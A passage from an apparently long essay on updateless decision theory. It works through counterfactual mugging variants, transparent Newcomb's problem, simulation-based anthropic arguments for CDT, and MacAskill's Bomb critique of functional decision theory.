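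Leong concludes that we should evaluate policies instead of individual actions. He considers evaluating actions except in cases that resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, but calls this "an unprincipled fudge".

### How correlation can replace concern

A reader of Leong's post objected that the agent has a selfish reason to pay. The agent's choice on heads is good evidence of what it would have done on tails, and Omega's forecast of that tails choice determines how much money the agent gets on heads. The agent can therefore pay for its own benefit, as someone might cooperate with an identical twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma without caring about the twin.

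We can work out how much correlation this takes. Suppose an agent following updateful EDT has heard "heads". Let x be the probability that it would have paid on tails, given that it pays now, and y the probability that it would have paid on tails, given that it refuses now. Paying is worth $10,000x − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000y. The agent pays if

x − y > 0.01,

which means that paying has to raise the chance that it would have paid on the other result by more than one percentage point. If x is 0.60 and y is 0.55, for instance, paying is worth $5,900 and refusing $5,500. LessWrong's wiki says that an updateful agent receives nothing in this game, but that is true only of agents that see no such connection, including any agent following CDT.

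Leong at first resisted the objection because he thought the two selves' choices should count as independent, since they observe different things. The reader replied with an example of twins who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in two rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. The twins can tell which room they are in, but nobody would expect the colour to make one cooperate and the other defect. Hearing "heads" instead of "tails" seems no more relevant to whether to pay.

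People had reached the same answer in a spin-off of *Counterfactual Mugging* about an alien abduction. One of them suggested a Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of yourself that saw the other side of Omega's coin. Another first thought timeless decision theory would recommend defecting, because nothing the agent did could improve its real situation. That person then accepted the correction that the output of the agent's algorithm also determines what the counterfactual agent does, and that Omega's real forecast depends on what the counterfactual agent does.

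Leong eventually conceded the point for an agent that knows it would do the same on both results but doesn't yet know what it will do. The second condition matters because an agent already certain that it would have refused on tails, whatever it does now, has x = y = 0 and so refuses.

He then suggested a repair, in which Omega asks for $200 on tails but still only $100 on heads. Being willing to pay $100 would no longer guarantee being willing to pay $200. But an EDT agent that hears "tails" still needs paying to raise the chance of having paid on heads by only two percentage points, so the change makes little difference. A demand of $9,000 on tails would work better. Paying on both results would leave the heads self with $9,900 and the tails self with $1,000, so both would still gain. But someone who would refuse to pay $9,000 might well pay $100. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this,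 paying on tails can raise the chance of having paid on heads by at most 50 points. That is worth $5,000, which is less than the $9,000 demanded, so the tails self doesn't pay.

The correlation that helps in the two-sided game doesn't help an agent that hears "tails" in the one-sided mugging, because Omega makes no forecast there that could bring it money. Even if the agent's choice told it with certainty what it would have done on heads, nothing it receives on tails depends on that. Its choice is also tied to Omega's forecast in the heads branch, but that forecast only brings money to the heads self. The reader who raised the objection therefore thought it consistent to pay in the two-sided game and refuse in the one-sided one, and Leong agreed that paying in the first doesn't commit anyone to paying in the second.

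In the two-sided game the two motives add up. Let d stand for x − y, and let w again be the concern weight. An agent that pays on heads loses $100 and expects to gain $10,000d in its own branch. It also secures $10,000 for its tails self, less $100d for the greater chance that the tails self would pay too. It should pay if

10,000d − 100 + w(10,000 − 100d) > 0.

When d and w are small, this is roughly d + w > 0.01. An agent with d and w both equal to 0.006 pays, although neither would be enough alone.

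Leong saw no obvious position between caring only about one's own branch and taking the expected utility over all of them. A reader suggested giving less weight to branches that split off further in the past, using weights r, r², r³ and so on, with r between 0 and 1. At Leong's prices, even a very small weight would make the agent pay. But if Omega asks for $9,000 on both results and the agent sees no correlation between its choices (d = 0), it pays only if w is above 0.9. An agent with w = 0.5 would refuse both times and get nothing, when paying both times would have left it with $1,000 on either result. For any w below 1, some price between $10,000w and $10,000 will produce such a loss. An agent whose choices are perfectly correlated pays at any price below $10,000, even if w is zero. An agent therefore loses in both branches only if it lacks both full concern and full correlation.

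### Leong's version with a sealed envelope

Leong later decided that the symmetry with the original mugging helped explain the case less than he had hoped. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen if it had landed the other way, and seals the written prediction in an envelope. It then explains the situation to you and asks for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would refuse, it does $1 million worth of damage to you.

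He argues against what he calls decision-theoretic consequentialism, which means no longer caring about worlds where one observed something different. Refusing to pay $1 is like pressing a button that saves you a dollar and destroys a million dollars in another world. People who would press it whatever they observed also lose the million in their own world, because their counterparts press it too.

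One reader objected that the other self doesn't exist, so Omega can neither ask it for money nor punish anyone for its refusal. The reply was that Omega's prediction is a fact about the actual world, and that someone who announces they would have refused gives Omega strong reason to predict a refusal. The envelope makes this easy to see, because the paper in it exists even though it describes something that never happened.

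Another reader thought the threat mattered because the original offer was closer to a bribe, while Omega now looks like an extortionist, and giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong accepted the point and stipulated that nobody will ever know what you did, that you can't discourage Omega, and that it will never do anything like this again.

The new prices make refusal look more foolish, but they also give more agents a selfish reason to pay. An EDT agent now pays if doing so raises the chance that it would have paid on the other result by more than one in a million. This makes the refined version a worse test of concern for counterfactual selves than the original, because almost any agent that sees a resemblance between its two selves will pay to protect itself.

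### Betting on Omega's coin

The discussion in which the two-sided case first appeared also produced an argument about the one-sided mugging. Suppose that two agents can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. The first doesn't care about its counterfactual self and will refuse to pay Omega. It bets X dollars on heads, so it ends with X on heads and −X on tails. The second, which will pay, bets X − $5,050 on heads, and a negative figure means a bet on tails. Its totals are

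heads: $10,000 + X − $5,050 = $4,950 + X

tails: −$100 − X + $5,050 = $4,950 − X.

The agent that pays is $4,950 ahead on either result, and its two totals always add up to $9,900. The refuser's two totals add up to zero whatever it bets, so it can never be ahead on both.

The arithmetic is right, but as one reply in the discussion objected, the bet changes the problem. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent first hears of Omega's offer after the coin has landed. Before then, it has no reason to bet $5,050 on tails. If it did know about the offer, it could commit to paying instead.

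The bet also makes it no easier to pay after the coin lands tails. Suppose X = 0, so the second agent has bet $5,050 on tails, and the coin lands tails. The agent has won $5,050, and Omega now asks it for $100. It keeps $4,950 if it pays and $5,050 if it refuses, so refusing is still $100 better in that branch, as it would be without the bet. The sure profit appears only when we compare two complete plans before the toss.

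The bet does show that an agent that can't rely on itself misses a guaranteed gain it would have liked to have. If it expects to refuse Omega, it can't safely bet $5,050 on tails, because on heads it would lose the bet and get nothing from Omega. This gives it a reason to commit in advance to paying, if it can, but no reason to care about a self in a branch it has already ruled out.

### Gains for every self and gains for some

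In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes cases by who benefits when an agent ignores an observation. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the same situation in which it has to choose. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. If the agent treats the forecast as given, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that knows this leaves the opaque box empty. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Demski adds that the claim that updatelessness has higher expected value in these cases depends entirely on one's prior.

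By this test, switching from two refusals to two payments in Leong's game is all-upside, because each self gains $9,900 even if the coin is heavily biased. But the game also contains mixed-upside choices. Suppose the agent would pay on heads but not on tails, and is considering paying on tails too. The tails self would drop from $10,000 to $9,900, while the heads self would rise from −$100 to $9,900. As in the one-sided mugging, one self would give up $100 so that the other could gain $10,000.

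Whether UDT recommends that further payment depends on how biased the coin is. If heads has a probability of 0.5 per cent, paying on heads alone is worth $9,949.50 on average and paying on both results is worth $9,900, so UDT recommends paying on heads alone. If the coin then lands heads, an agent following UDT loses $100 and gets nothing back, while an agent who never pays loses nothing. So the claim that an updateless agent gets $9,900 on either result holds only if each side has a probability of at least about 1 per cent.

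Demski points out that a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without accepting the sacrifices in mixed-upside cases, and he finds it plausible that we want a different mechanism for each. Leong, however, argues that his own case defeats the strongest objection to paying in the one-sided mugging, which is that we should consider only branches consistent with what we know.

That objection combines two claims. The first is that what the agent would have done in an excluded branch doesn't affect how well it does in its own. Leong's game refutes this, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. The second is that what happens to anyone in an excluded branch doesn't matter. Someone who believes this can still pay Omega in Leong's game, to gain $9,900 themselves, and refuse to pay the $100 in Nesov's.

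## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes: preferences that change on seeing the contents

When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, what the agent sees depends on how it would respond to seeing it, whereas in Omega's coin games the coin determines what the agent sees. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a transparent version in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022) to argue that the dispute about updating is mostly about what agents want.

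The agent can see into both boxes and may take one or both. The small box always holds $1,000. The big one holds $10,000 if a very accurate predictor expected the agent to leave the small box alone whatever it saw in the big one. Otherwise the big box is empty.

The agent sees that the large box is either full or empty, and in each case can take or leave the small box, which makes four policies. The last column is for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about whether the agent would always leave the small box.

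| Policy | Value with a perfect predictor | Value at 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box whatever it sees | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Leave it if the big box is full, take it if empty | $1,000 | $1,090 |
| Take it if the big box is full, leave it if empty | $0 | $110 |
| Take it whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The predictor can be accurate even about an agent who follows the third policy, though one reader thought this impossible because an agent could adopt the policy out of spite and do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected. The predictor only has to work out whether the agent would leave the small box in both cases. This agent wouldn't, so the predictor correctly leaves the big box empty.

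The agent does best to adopt the first policy before looking, but once it sees the contents, it gains by breaking that policy. If the big box is full, taking both yields $11,000 instead of $10,000, and if it is empty, taking the small box yields $1,000 instead of nothing. *Coherent Care* notes that CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, though EDT does so only if the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. If the predictor never made mistakes, an agent looking at a full box would give zero probability to taking the small one, so the expected value conditional on taking it would be undefined.

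An EDT agent would therefore prefer not to look. Without looking, it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes only the big box and expects $9,900. It expects only $1,100 if it looks, so it should be willing to pay up to $8,800 for a blindfold. A CDT agent gains nothing from a blindfold, because it takes both boxes either way.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case with much the same structure. You are stranded in the desert with no cash, and a driver who is good at predicting people offers you a lift to town if you will pay on arrival. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying. But if the driver can tell that you wouldn't pay, they leave you in the desert. One of Christiano's readers thought "intuitively" was an odd word for the case for taking the small box, but felt an intuitive pull towards paying the driver, because of "a handshake across time and possibility".

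Arriving in town corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Being stranded corresponds to seeing an empty box, except that the stranded hitchhiker has nothing to decide. The closest match is therefore another common version of the problem, in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In that version, an agent that leaves the small box has already received its reward, as the hitchhiker has. Christiano's condition, "whatever it saw", also requires an agent to leave the small box when the large one is empty, and so get nothing. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, this happens to one in a hundred of the agents that always leave the small box. They resemble the person who pays Omega after tails, because their policy could have enriched only someone who saw something else.

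DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends taking both boxes much as it defends refusing Omega. Someone who has seen the contents is certain of them, so nothing they decide now can make the money more likely to be there. Leaving the small box is the more profitable policy only under a prior they no longer hold.

The defence is less convincing here, though. People who refuse Omega after tails end up richer in the world they live in, but people who take the small box usually end up with $1,000, while those who would leave it usually end up with $10,000. DiGiovanni can still say that the second group already had more money available when they looked, and that neither group's choice after looking put the money there.

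### A creature whose goals change at midnight

Christiano thinks it isn't obvious what to do if the predictor is accurate enough, but he traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in what the agent wants. He asks us to imagine a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day but gets new goals every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday joy and happiness. The Monday creature has good reason to prevent the change if it can. But the Tuesday creature isn't irrational to pursue joy, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects just because the same body was working on them.

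A person who wants money only for themselves also has preferences that change in a similar way when they look into the big box. Before looking, they care about every version of themselves they might turn out to be, in proportion to its probability. When they see that the box is empty, they stop caring about the versions who see a full one. Taking the $1,000 then makes sense by their new preferences, although by their old ones it is part of a very bad outcome. The blindfold helps this person because it keeps out the new information that would change their preferences. It wouldn't help the creature, whose preferences change as time passes.

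On this account, most of what people call updatelessness is keeping one's preferences constant. An agent that saw an empty box but still cared about the versions of itself that see a full one could leave the $1,000 for their sake, if it also believed its choice was connected to the forecast.

The obvious objection is that looking into a box changes one's beliefs but not one's preferences. Christiano replies with an example of two copies, both real, who care about each other until a bell tells each which one it is. The algebra of UDT also partly supports his view, since setting a branch's probability to zero affects an agent's choices in the same way as ceasing to care what happens there. When the interviewer Robert Wiblin asked whether the disagreement about updatelessness was largely semantic, Christiano agreed. But a reader pointed out that some of what we learn makes us better at making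 decisions, and it would be strange to call that a change in what we want.

If looking changes the agent's preferences, the agent has a reason to act on this instability before it looks but not afterwards. Christiano suggested two reasons why the Tuesday creature might still cooperate with its other selves. Its choice might be correlated with the Monday creature's, or the Monday creature might have helped it only because it predicted some repayment. A reader replied that an ordinary EDT agent would not be persuaded by these reasons if it already knew how helpful the Monday creature had been. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for UDT agents or for agents who suspect they exist in someone's imagination. He concludes that reflective consistency gives little reason to leave the small box. He also no longer finds updating very plausible as a basic principle, and is tentatively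 comfortable using UDT.

There is a better case for fixing your preferences before looking. Someone in the discussion noted that if your preferences were about to change at random into either A or B, it would be worth paying to have them become a suitable mixture of the two instead. With transparent boxes, A might be caring only about the selves who see a full box, and B caring only about those who see an empty one. You already have the mixture, so you would be paying to keep your preferences as they are.

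Another reader compared this to brainwashing, since it prevents later people from wanting what they would otherwise want. A third doubted that the gains were mostly mutual. Later selves who closely resemble each other could often make mutually beneficial trades anyway, because their choices are correlated. Fixed preferences mainly add a transfer from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to be helped, which predictably leaves some selves worse off.

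This applies to someone who wants the money for themselves. A person who would give it away may have the same preferences after seeing that the big box is empty. They leave the small box if they still care about the people who would have benefited in the world where the big one was full. If they care only about people in the actual world, they take the $1,000 and spend it on them. Christiano thinks a rational mind could work either way. He says his own concern for others stays roughly the same after such an observation, but his concern for himself doesn't. Dai had considered a similar split when discussing partial concern.

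### Making other selves richer or making them likelier

Christiano's description suggests that the agent who sees an empty box is refusing to do its full-box selves a favour. One reader objected that leaving the small box would do them no favour, because it would make them more likely to exist but no richer. If the agent would leave the small box on seeing a full box, every version that sees a full box gets $10,000, whatever the agent would do on seeing an empty one. Its response to an empty box affects only how likely the box is to be full. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, that probability is 99 per cent if the agent would respond by leaving the small box and 1 per cent if it would take it.

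In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the heads self has a probability of one half whatever the agent would do on tails, and the agent's willingness to pay makes that self $10,000 richer. UDT weighs the two kinds of benefit equally, so raising the probability of a $10,000 outcome by 98 percentage points counts exactly as much as giving $9,800 to someone who is certain to exist.

But concern for someone ordinarily means wanting that person's life to go well. You can care about a friend without wanting there to be more people as fortunate as your friend. An agent with this kind of concern for its counterfactual selves has no reason to leave the small box when it sees that the large one is empty, because leaving it won't make any of them better off. To leave it, the agent must want something else. It might want fortunate versions of itself to be the ones that exist, or it might still want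 what it wanted before looking, that whichever self it turned out to be would have as much money as possible. It seems misleading to call either desire concern for a counterfactual self.

The concern weight, w, also has a different effect here. When the agent sees that the large box is empty, leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × $10,000 × w, or $9,900w. Taking it is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $10,000 × w, or $990 + $100w. The agent leaves the small box if w is above about 0.101.

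Now suppose the agent would leave the small box if it saw that the large box was empty, but it actually sees that the large box is full. Set w to zero. Leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900, and taking it is worth 0.01 × $11,000 = $110. So the agent leaves it, even though it cares only about its actual self. An agent that updates gives the full box a probability of 1 whatever it does, so it compares $10,000 with $11,000 and takes both boxes.

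In the coin games, setting w to zero led to the same choices as updating, because nothing the agent did could change the odds of heads. With transparent boxes, the two can lead to different choices, because the updating agent stops caring about its other selves and also ignores how its policy affects the chance of being in its own situation. Someone can therefore reject all concern for counterfactual selves and still leave the small box on seeing that the large box is full, without being inconsistent.

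### Wondering whether one is the simulation

As in counterfactual mugging, an agent may wonder whether it is only a simulation run by the predictor. If the predictor simulates the agent in detail, Christiano counts three copies: two simulated ones, one seeing an empty box and the other a full box, and the real agent.

Suppose an agent looking at an empty box thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a simulation. If it is real, it gains $1,000 by taking the small box, so taking has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. If it is simulated, leaving the small box can lead the predictor to fill the big one, so leaving has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the real person outside the simulation. An agent that cares only about its own future experiences takes the small box, because a simulation never gets to spend the money. But an agent should leave the small box if it cares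 about the person outside more than roughly a tenth as much as it cares about itself. So should an altruist who trusts that person to spend the money well.

The agent leaves the small box because it cares about the person outside, who really exists, and is unsure which of the two it is. This takes roughly as much altruism as it did for an agent with no such doubt, which needed a concern weight of about a tenth to leave the small box. An observer who sees an agent leave $1,000 behind therefore can't tell whether it cares about someone who doesn't exist or suspects that it is inside the simulation.

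The 50 per cent figure depends on what the agent would do. If the agent would take the small box on seeing the big one empty, a perfect predictor leaves the big box empty, and two copies of the agent see it empty, one simulated and one real. If the agent would always leave the small box, the predictor fills the big one, and only a simulated copy sees it empty.

One reader argued that everyone should leave the small box, even people who care only about the real world, because anyone who leaves it when the large box is empty must be a simulation and so has nothing to lose. This won't persuade a selfish agent that hasn't yet decided. Leaving the small box would prove that the agent is a simulation and gets nothing, whereas taking it would keep an even chance of a real $1,000. The argument works better when the large box is full, because a real agent that would take the small box in that case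 never sees the large box full.

The altruist's choice also depends on what the simulation is for. Another reader imagined a predictor that simulates the same scene but fills a real box with $10,000 only if the simulated agent takes the $1,000. Let q be the probability that a simulated agent is in Christiano's problem, and 1 − q the probability that it is in this reversed one. With an even chance of being simulated, leaving the small box gains the outside person an expected $5,000 × (2q − 1) and costs a real self an expected $500. An agent that cares about both equally should leave the box only if q is above 0.55. It therefore has to judge how likely each kind of predictor is, as does the mugger's victim who considers No-mega.

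Christiano mentions an extreme form of this doubt. Whenever it matters what an agent would do on seeing something false, one can say that a version of the agent exists in the hypothetical and sees it. An agent that thinks this way never fully rules anything out. If it also has no indexical preferences (preferences about "me" or "now" that it couldn't restate as preferences about the world as a whole), it would act the same way under CDT, EDT and UDT. Christiano only partly accepts this view. He thinks explicitly about his preferences over worlds he believes don't exist, partly because he isn't sure whether our world is being imagined in some real one.

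### When CDT accepts the best policy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent with an even chance of being the predictor's simulation values taking only the opaque box at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, because in the simulation its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. This calculation counts the million as a gain even when the agent is simulated and someone else will collect it. Cooper and colleagues assign utility to the outcome of the whole problem, so the simulated agent wants what is good for the real one from the start.

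With a less accurate predictor, the agent has to decide how likely it is to be a simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability r and otherwise fills the box at random. A policy of taking one box then raises the chance of the million by r, so it is better than taking both if r × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. One way to assign beliefs, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding, is to count the expected number of copies in each position. There is always one real agent and on average r simulated ones, so the agent's probability of being a simulation is r/(1 + r). CDT then favours one box by (r × $1,000,000 − $1,000)/(1 + r), which is positive exactly when one-boxing is the better policy.

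The rival method, halfing, keeps the probability that the predictor runs a simulation at r and splits it evenly between the two copies, so the agent has a probability of r/2 of being simulated. If r is 0.0015, taking one box is the better policy by $500, but a CDT agent using halfing expects it to cost about $249 and takes both boxes. The simulation argument therefore depends on counting copies the right way as well as on the agent's doubt about whether it is simulated.

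Cooper and colleagues generalise this to problems in which other parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. A dependence function gives the probability that each of them will act in a certain way for every policy the agent might adopt, including randomised ones. A predictor that runs finitely many simulations and sees only the actions they take can reproduce the function exactly if and only if the function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. For other functions, Cooper and colleagues construct beliefs about where the agent is without assuming that anyone runs the simulations.

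They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable (it has no jumps or kinks), CDT combined with such beliefs accepts every policy that is best ex ante. CDT accepts a policy when an agent that expects to follow it sees no action that would do better. More exactly, CDT accepts a policy if and only if the slope of ex ante expected utility from that policy towards each action is zero or negative.

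A best policy passes that test, but a bad policy can pass too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore gives herself a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88. CDT accepts this policy, but it also accepts cooperating with probability of about 0.36 and always defecting. The 0.36 policy is the worst she could adopt, but it passes because the slope of her expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

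CDT can also accept a policy of always leaving the small box when the boxes are transparent. To extend their result to agents that can make several observations, Cooper and colleagues test the response to each observation while keeping the other responses fixed. Suppose Christiano's predictor simulates the agent once with an empty box and once with a full one, and fills the real box only if both simulations leave the $1,000. An agent that expects always to leave the small box, and now sees that the big one is empty, is sure that it is a simulation. Taking the $1,000 would cost the person outside $10,000, so the agent leaves it. If the big box is full, the agent might be real, but a 50 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 doesn't outweigh a 50 per cent chance of costing the person outside $10,000, so it leaves the small box then too.

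The same reasoning also permits always taking the small box. An agent that expects to do so, and sees that the large box is empty, thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. If it is simulated, leaving the small box achieves nothing, because the other simulation will take the $1,000 and the predictor will leave the real large box empty anyway. If it is real, leaving the small box costs $1,000. So it takes the small box, and the person outside the simulation ends up with $1,000, even though every copy wants that person to have $10,000. Concern for a real self and uncertainty about being simulated secure the $10,000 only if the two simulated copies also expect each other to leave the small box.

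The result can fail altogether when the dependence function jumps. In a case devised by Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it forecasts any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining is worth 0 and poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink infers that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent not to drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. Drinking therefore looks better, and CDT rejects the best policy.

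Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable set of beliefs about where one is can prevent this. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, treats its own choice as making that copy's choice more likely, and gives no probability to situations that never arise under its policy. The paper's positive results also assume that the copies randomise independently. A predictor that emptied Christiano's big box at the slightest chance of the agent taking the small one would produce the same kind of jump, so the theorems don't guarantee that CDT would accept leaving the $1,000.

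## The Bomb case: accepting a known disaster for the sake of a policy

Keeping to the best policy can require a much larger sacrifice than leaving $1,000 behind in a transparent box. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with much the same structure in which an agent that keeps to the best policy burns to death. He is criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following FDT asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, assuming that a predictor who models the procedure gets the same output. In a comment on the critique, Demski calls FDT an umbrella term for theories of this sort and UDT a more concrete example, so the case tests both.

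You must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and taking that box will set it off and burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast your choice by simulating you. She put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one, and otherwise kept it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. She wrote a note explaining that she expected you to take the right box. You have a happy life. You are also the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again, so your choice can't affect your reputation or later dealings.

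MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking the left box even though the agent knows what will happen, while CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

### Before and after seeing the bomb

Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. The two policies differ only in what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If the left box is empty, the agent takes it and pays nothing under either policy.

| | Would go left on seeing a bomb | Would go right on seeing a bomb |
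|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a bomb | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 − 10⁻²⁴ |
| Expected loss before looking | 10⁻²⁴ × D | Almost exactly $100 |
| Loss once the bomb is in view | D | $100 |

Ex ante, going left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. The whole world produces about $10¹⁴ worth of goods and services a year. Someone who would give up all of that to stay alive should still prefer the policy of going left, because 10⁻²⁴ × $10¹⁴ is a tiny fraction of a cent. A person who really lived by the rule that no sum of money makes up for death couldn't cross a road to collect $100.

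After seeing the bomb, an agent that updates compares D with $100 and goes right. An agent following UDT still uses the middle row of the table, so it goes left.

One reader complained that people handle tiny chances of horrible outcomes badly. Most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor err more often. If the predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a policy of going left costs $50 on average and a policy of going right costs $95. An agent that sees the fine in the left box and still goes left loses $1,000 instead of $100. That choice still looks odd, but much less odd than choosing to burn to death, which suggests that some of the horror at MacAskill's case comes from the stakes.

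The advice to go left also depends on extraordinary confidence in the predictor. Suppose D is $10 million and the agent's prior includes a small chance, c, that the predictor only tossed a coin to decide where to put the bomb. A policy of going left then has an expected loss of about c/2 × $10 million. If c is more than about one in 50,000, this loss exceeds $100 and UDT recommends going right. Hardly anyone could be sure enough of a stranger's powers to put c below that, so a real follower of UDT who found a bomb in the box would probably pay the $100 to go right. But MacAskill's argument relies only on the case as stipulated, in which UDT does recommend going left despite the bomb.

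### Judging the act and judging the agent

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows what situation it is in and what each action would bring, it should choose the action with the highest utility. He regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

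Several readers pointed out that the principle also forbids paying Parfit's driver once you are safely in town. Defenders of FDT think you should pay, so they already reject the principle. But someone can agree with them about the driver and still go right in Bomb. The hitchhiker who pays has already received the lift, but the person who takes the bomb has gained nothing from being disposed to go left, because the predictor wrongly predicted that they would go right.

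In reply, Demski compares that person to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and complains that the bet was foolish. Another commenter is reminded of people who mock the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. These comparisons show that a good policy can end badly. But the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. The two sides disagree about whether that person should pay.

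Demski also explains that he thinks FDT does better in the sense that it should have the highest expected utility as judged by the prior for the problem. MacAskill finds this standard implausible. He argues that if your prior was that you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. As with Dai's urn, a policy can respond to evidence while the prior stays the same. The sandwich case differs from Bomb because what you would choose if you preferred hummus doesn't affect whether you prefer it.

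MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and agents separately, using CDT for both, a view he calls global CDT. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Applied to Bomb, the view allows that it was best to be someone who would go left, but going left is still a mistake. Demski objects that evaluating acts and agents separately doesn't settle the conflict between the two evaluations. If they could choose a procedure for later problems, followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory, while followers of FDT would keep theirs.

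The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had already denied that an act is rational just because agents who act that way tend to do better. He did so in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend refusing, because people known to refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived and avoiding it "isn't on the table". Someone who sees the bomb in the left box can likewise say that an empty left box isn't on the table.

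Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population that includes those who never receive a threat. He would rather compare how agents do in the decisions they actually face, however those decisions came about. By that measure, a person who sees the bomb does far better by going right. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds that how well a type of agent does depends on the predictors it meets. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. Those agents leave with $1,001,000, while agents who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000. This is a good reply to the claim that FDT agents do better in general, but a weaker objection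 to the policy of going left in Bomb, because there the agent knows which predictor it is dealing with.

Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs some way to bind itself, by turning its later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. But an automaton doesn't decide anything when the time comes, so a rational person who had bound themselves could end up taking the bomb, though on his view nobody could rationally choose it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) similarly argues that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One response was that this wins the argument by definition.

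### Whether you might be the simulation

Dai noticed that the case doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation sees. Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty left box. It takes that box, as anyone would, so the predictor leaves the real box empty unless she makes a mistake. What the agent would do on seeing a bomb then no longer affects the predictor's forecast. A policy of going left on seeing a bomb has an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × D, and a policy of going right has an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × $100. UDT therefore recommends going right too.

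If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent that sees one can wonder whether it is the simulation. As with the transparent boxes, the odds depend on what the agent would do. One commenter argued for going left because you are almost certainly simulated, but that is true only of agents who would go left. An agent who would go right nearly always sees a bomb in reality as well as in the simulation, so its chance of being simulated is about even. If it expects any other copy to go right, then by going left it would risk a horrible death to save that copy $100. It should go right even if it cares about the other copy as much as about itself. The possibility of being simulated therefore gives little reason to go left to anyone who isn't already disposed to do so.

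A forum member had made a related argument about Schwarz's blackmail case, that the person receiving the threat might be hypothetical and that refusing to pay makes this very likely. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

The predictor could also make her forecast without simulating anyone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the problem this way as Bomb*. Omega forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in the left box, and the right box holds a glitter bomb that will take you hours to clean up. This version removes the ambiguity, and the best policy ex ante is still to go left.

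### Selfish people who never committed themselves

Dai thinks one version of MacAskill's argument works, at least against using UDT as a theory for humans. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb and you are indexically selfish, meaning you care about whichever person is "me". If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so nothing you do matters to you. If you are real, going left will burn you to death. So you go right. A UDT agent can't reason like this, because its utility function is defined over histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". It can value some copies more than others, but it can't change those values when it finds out which copy it is.

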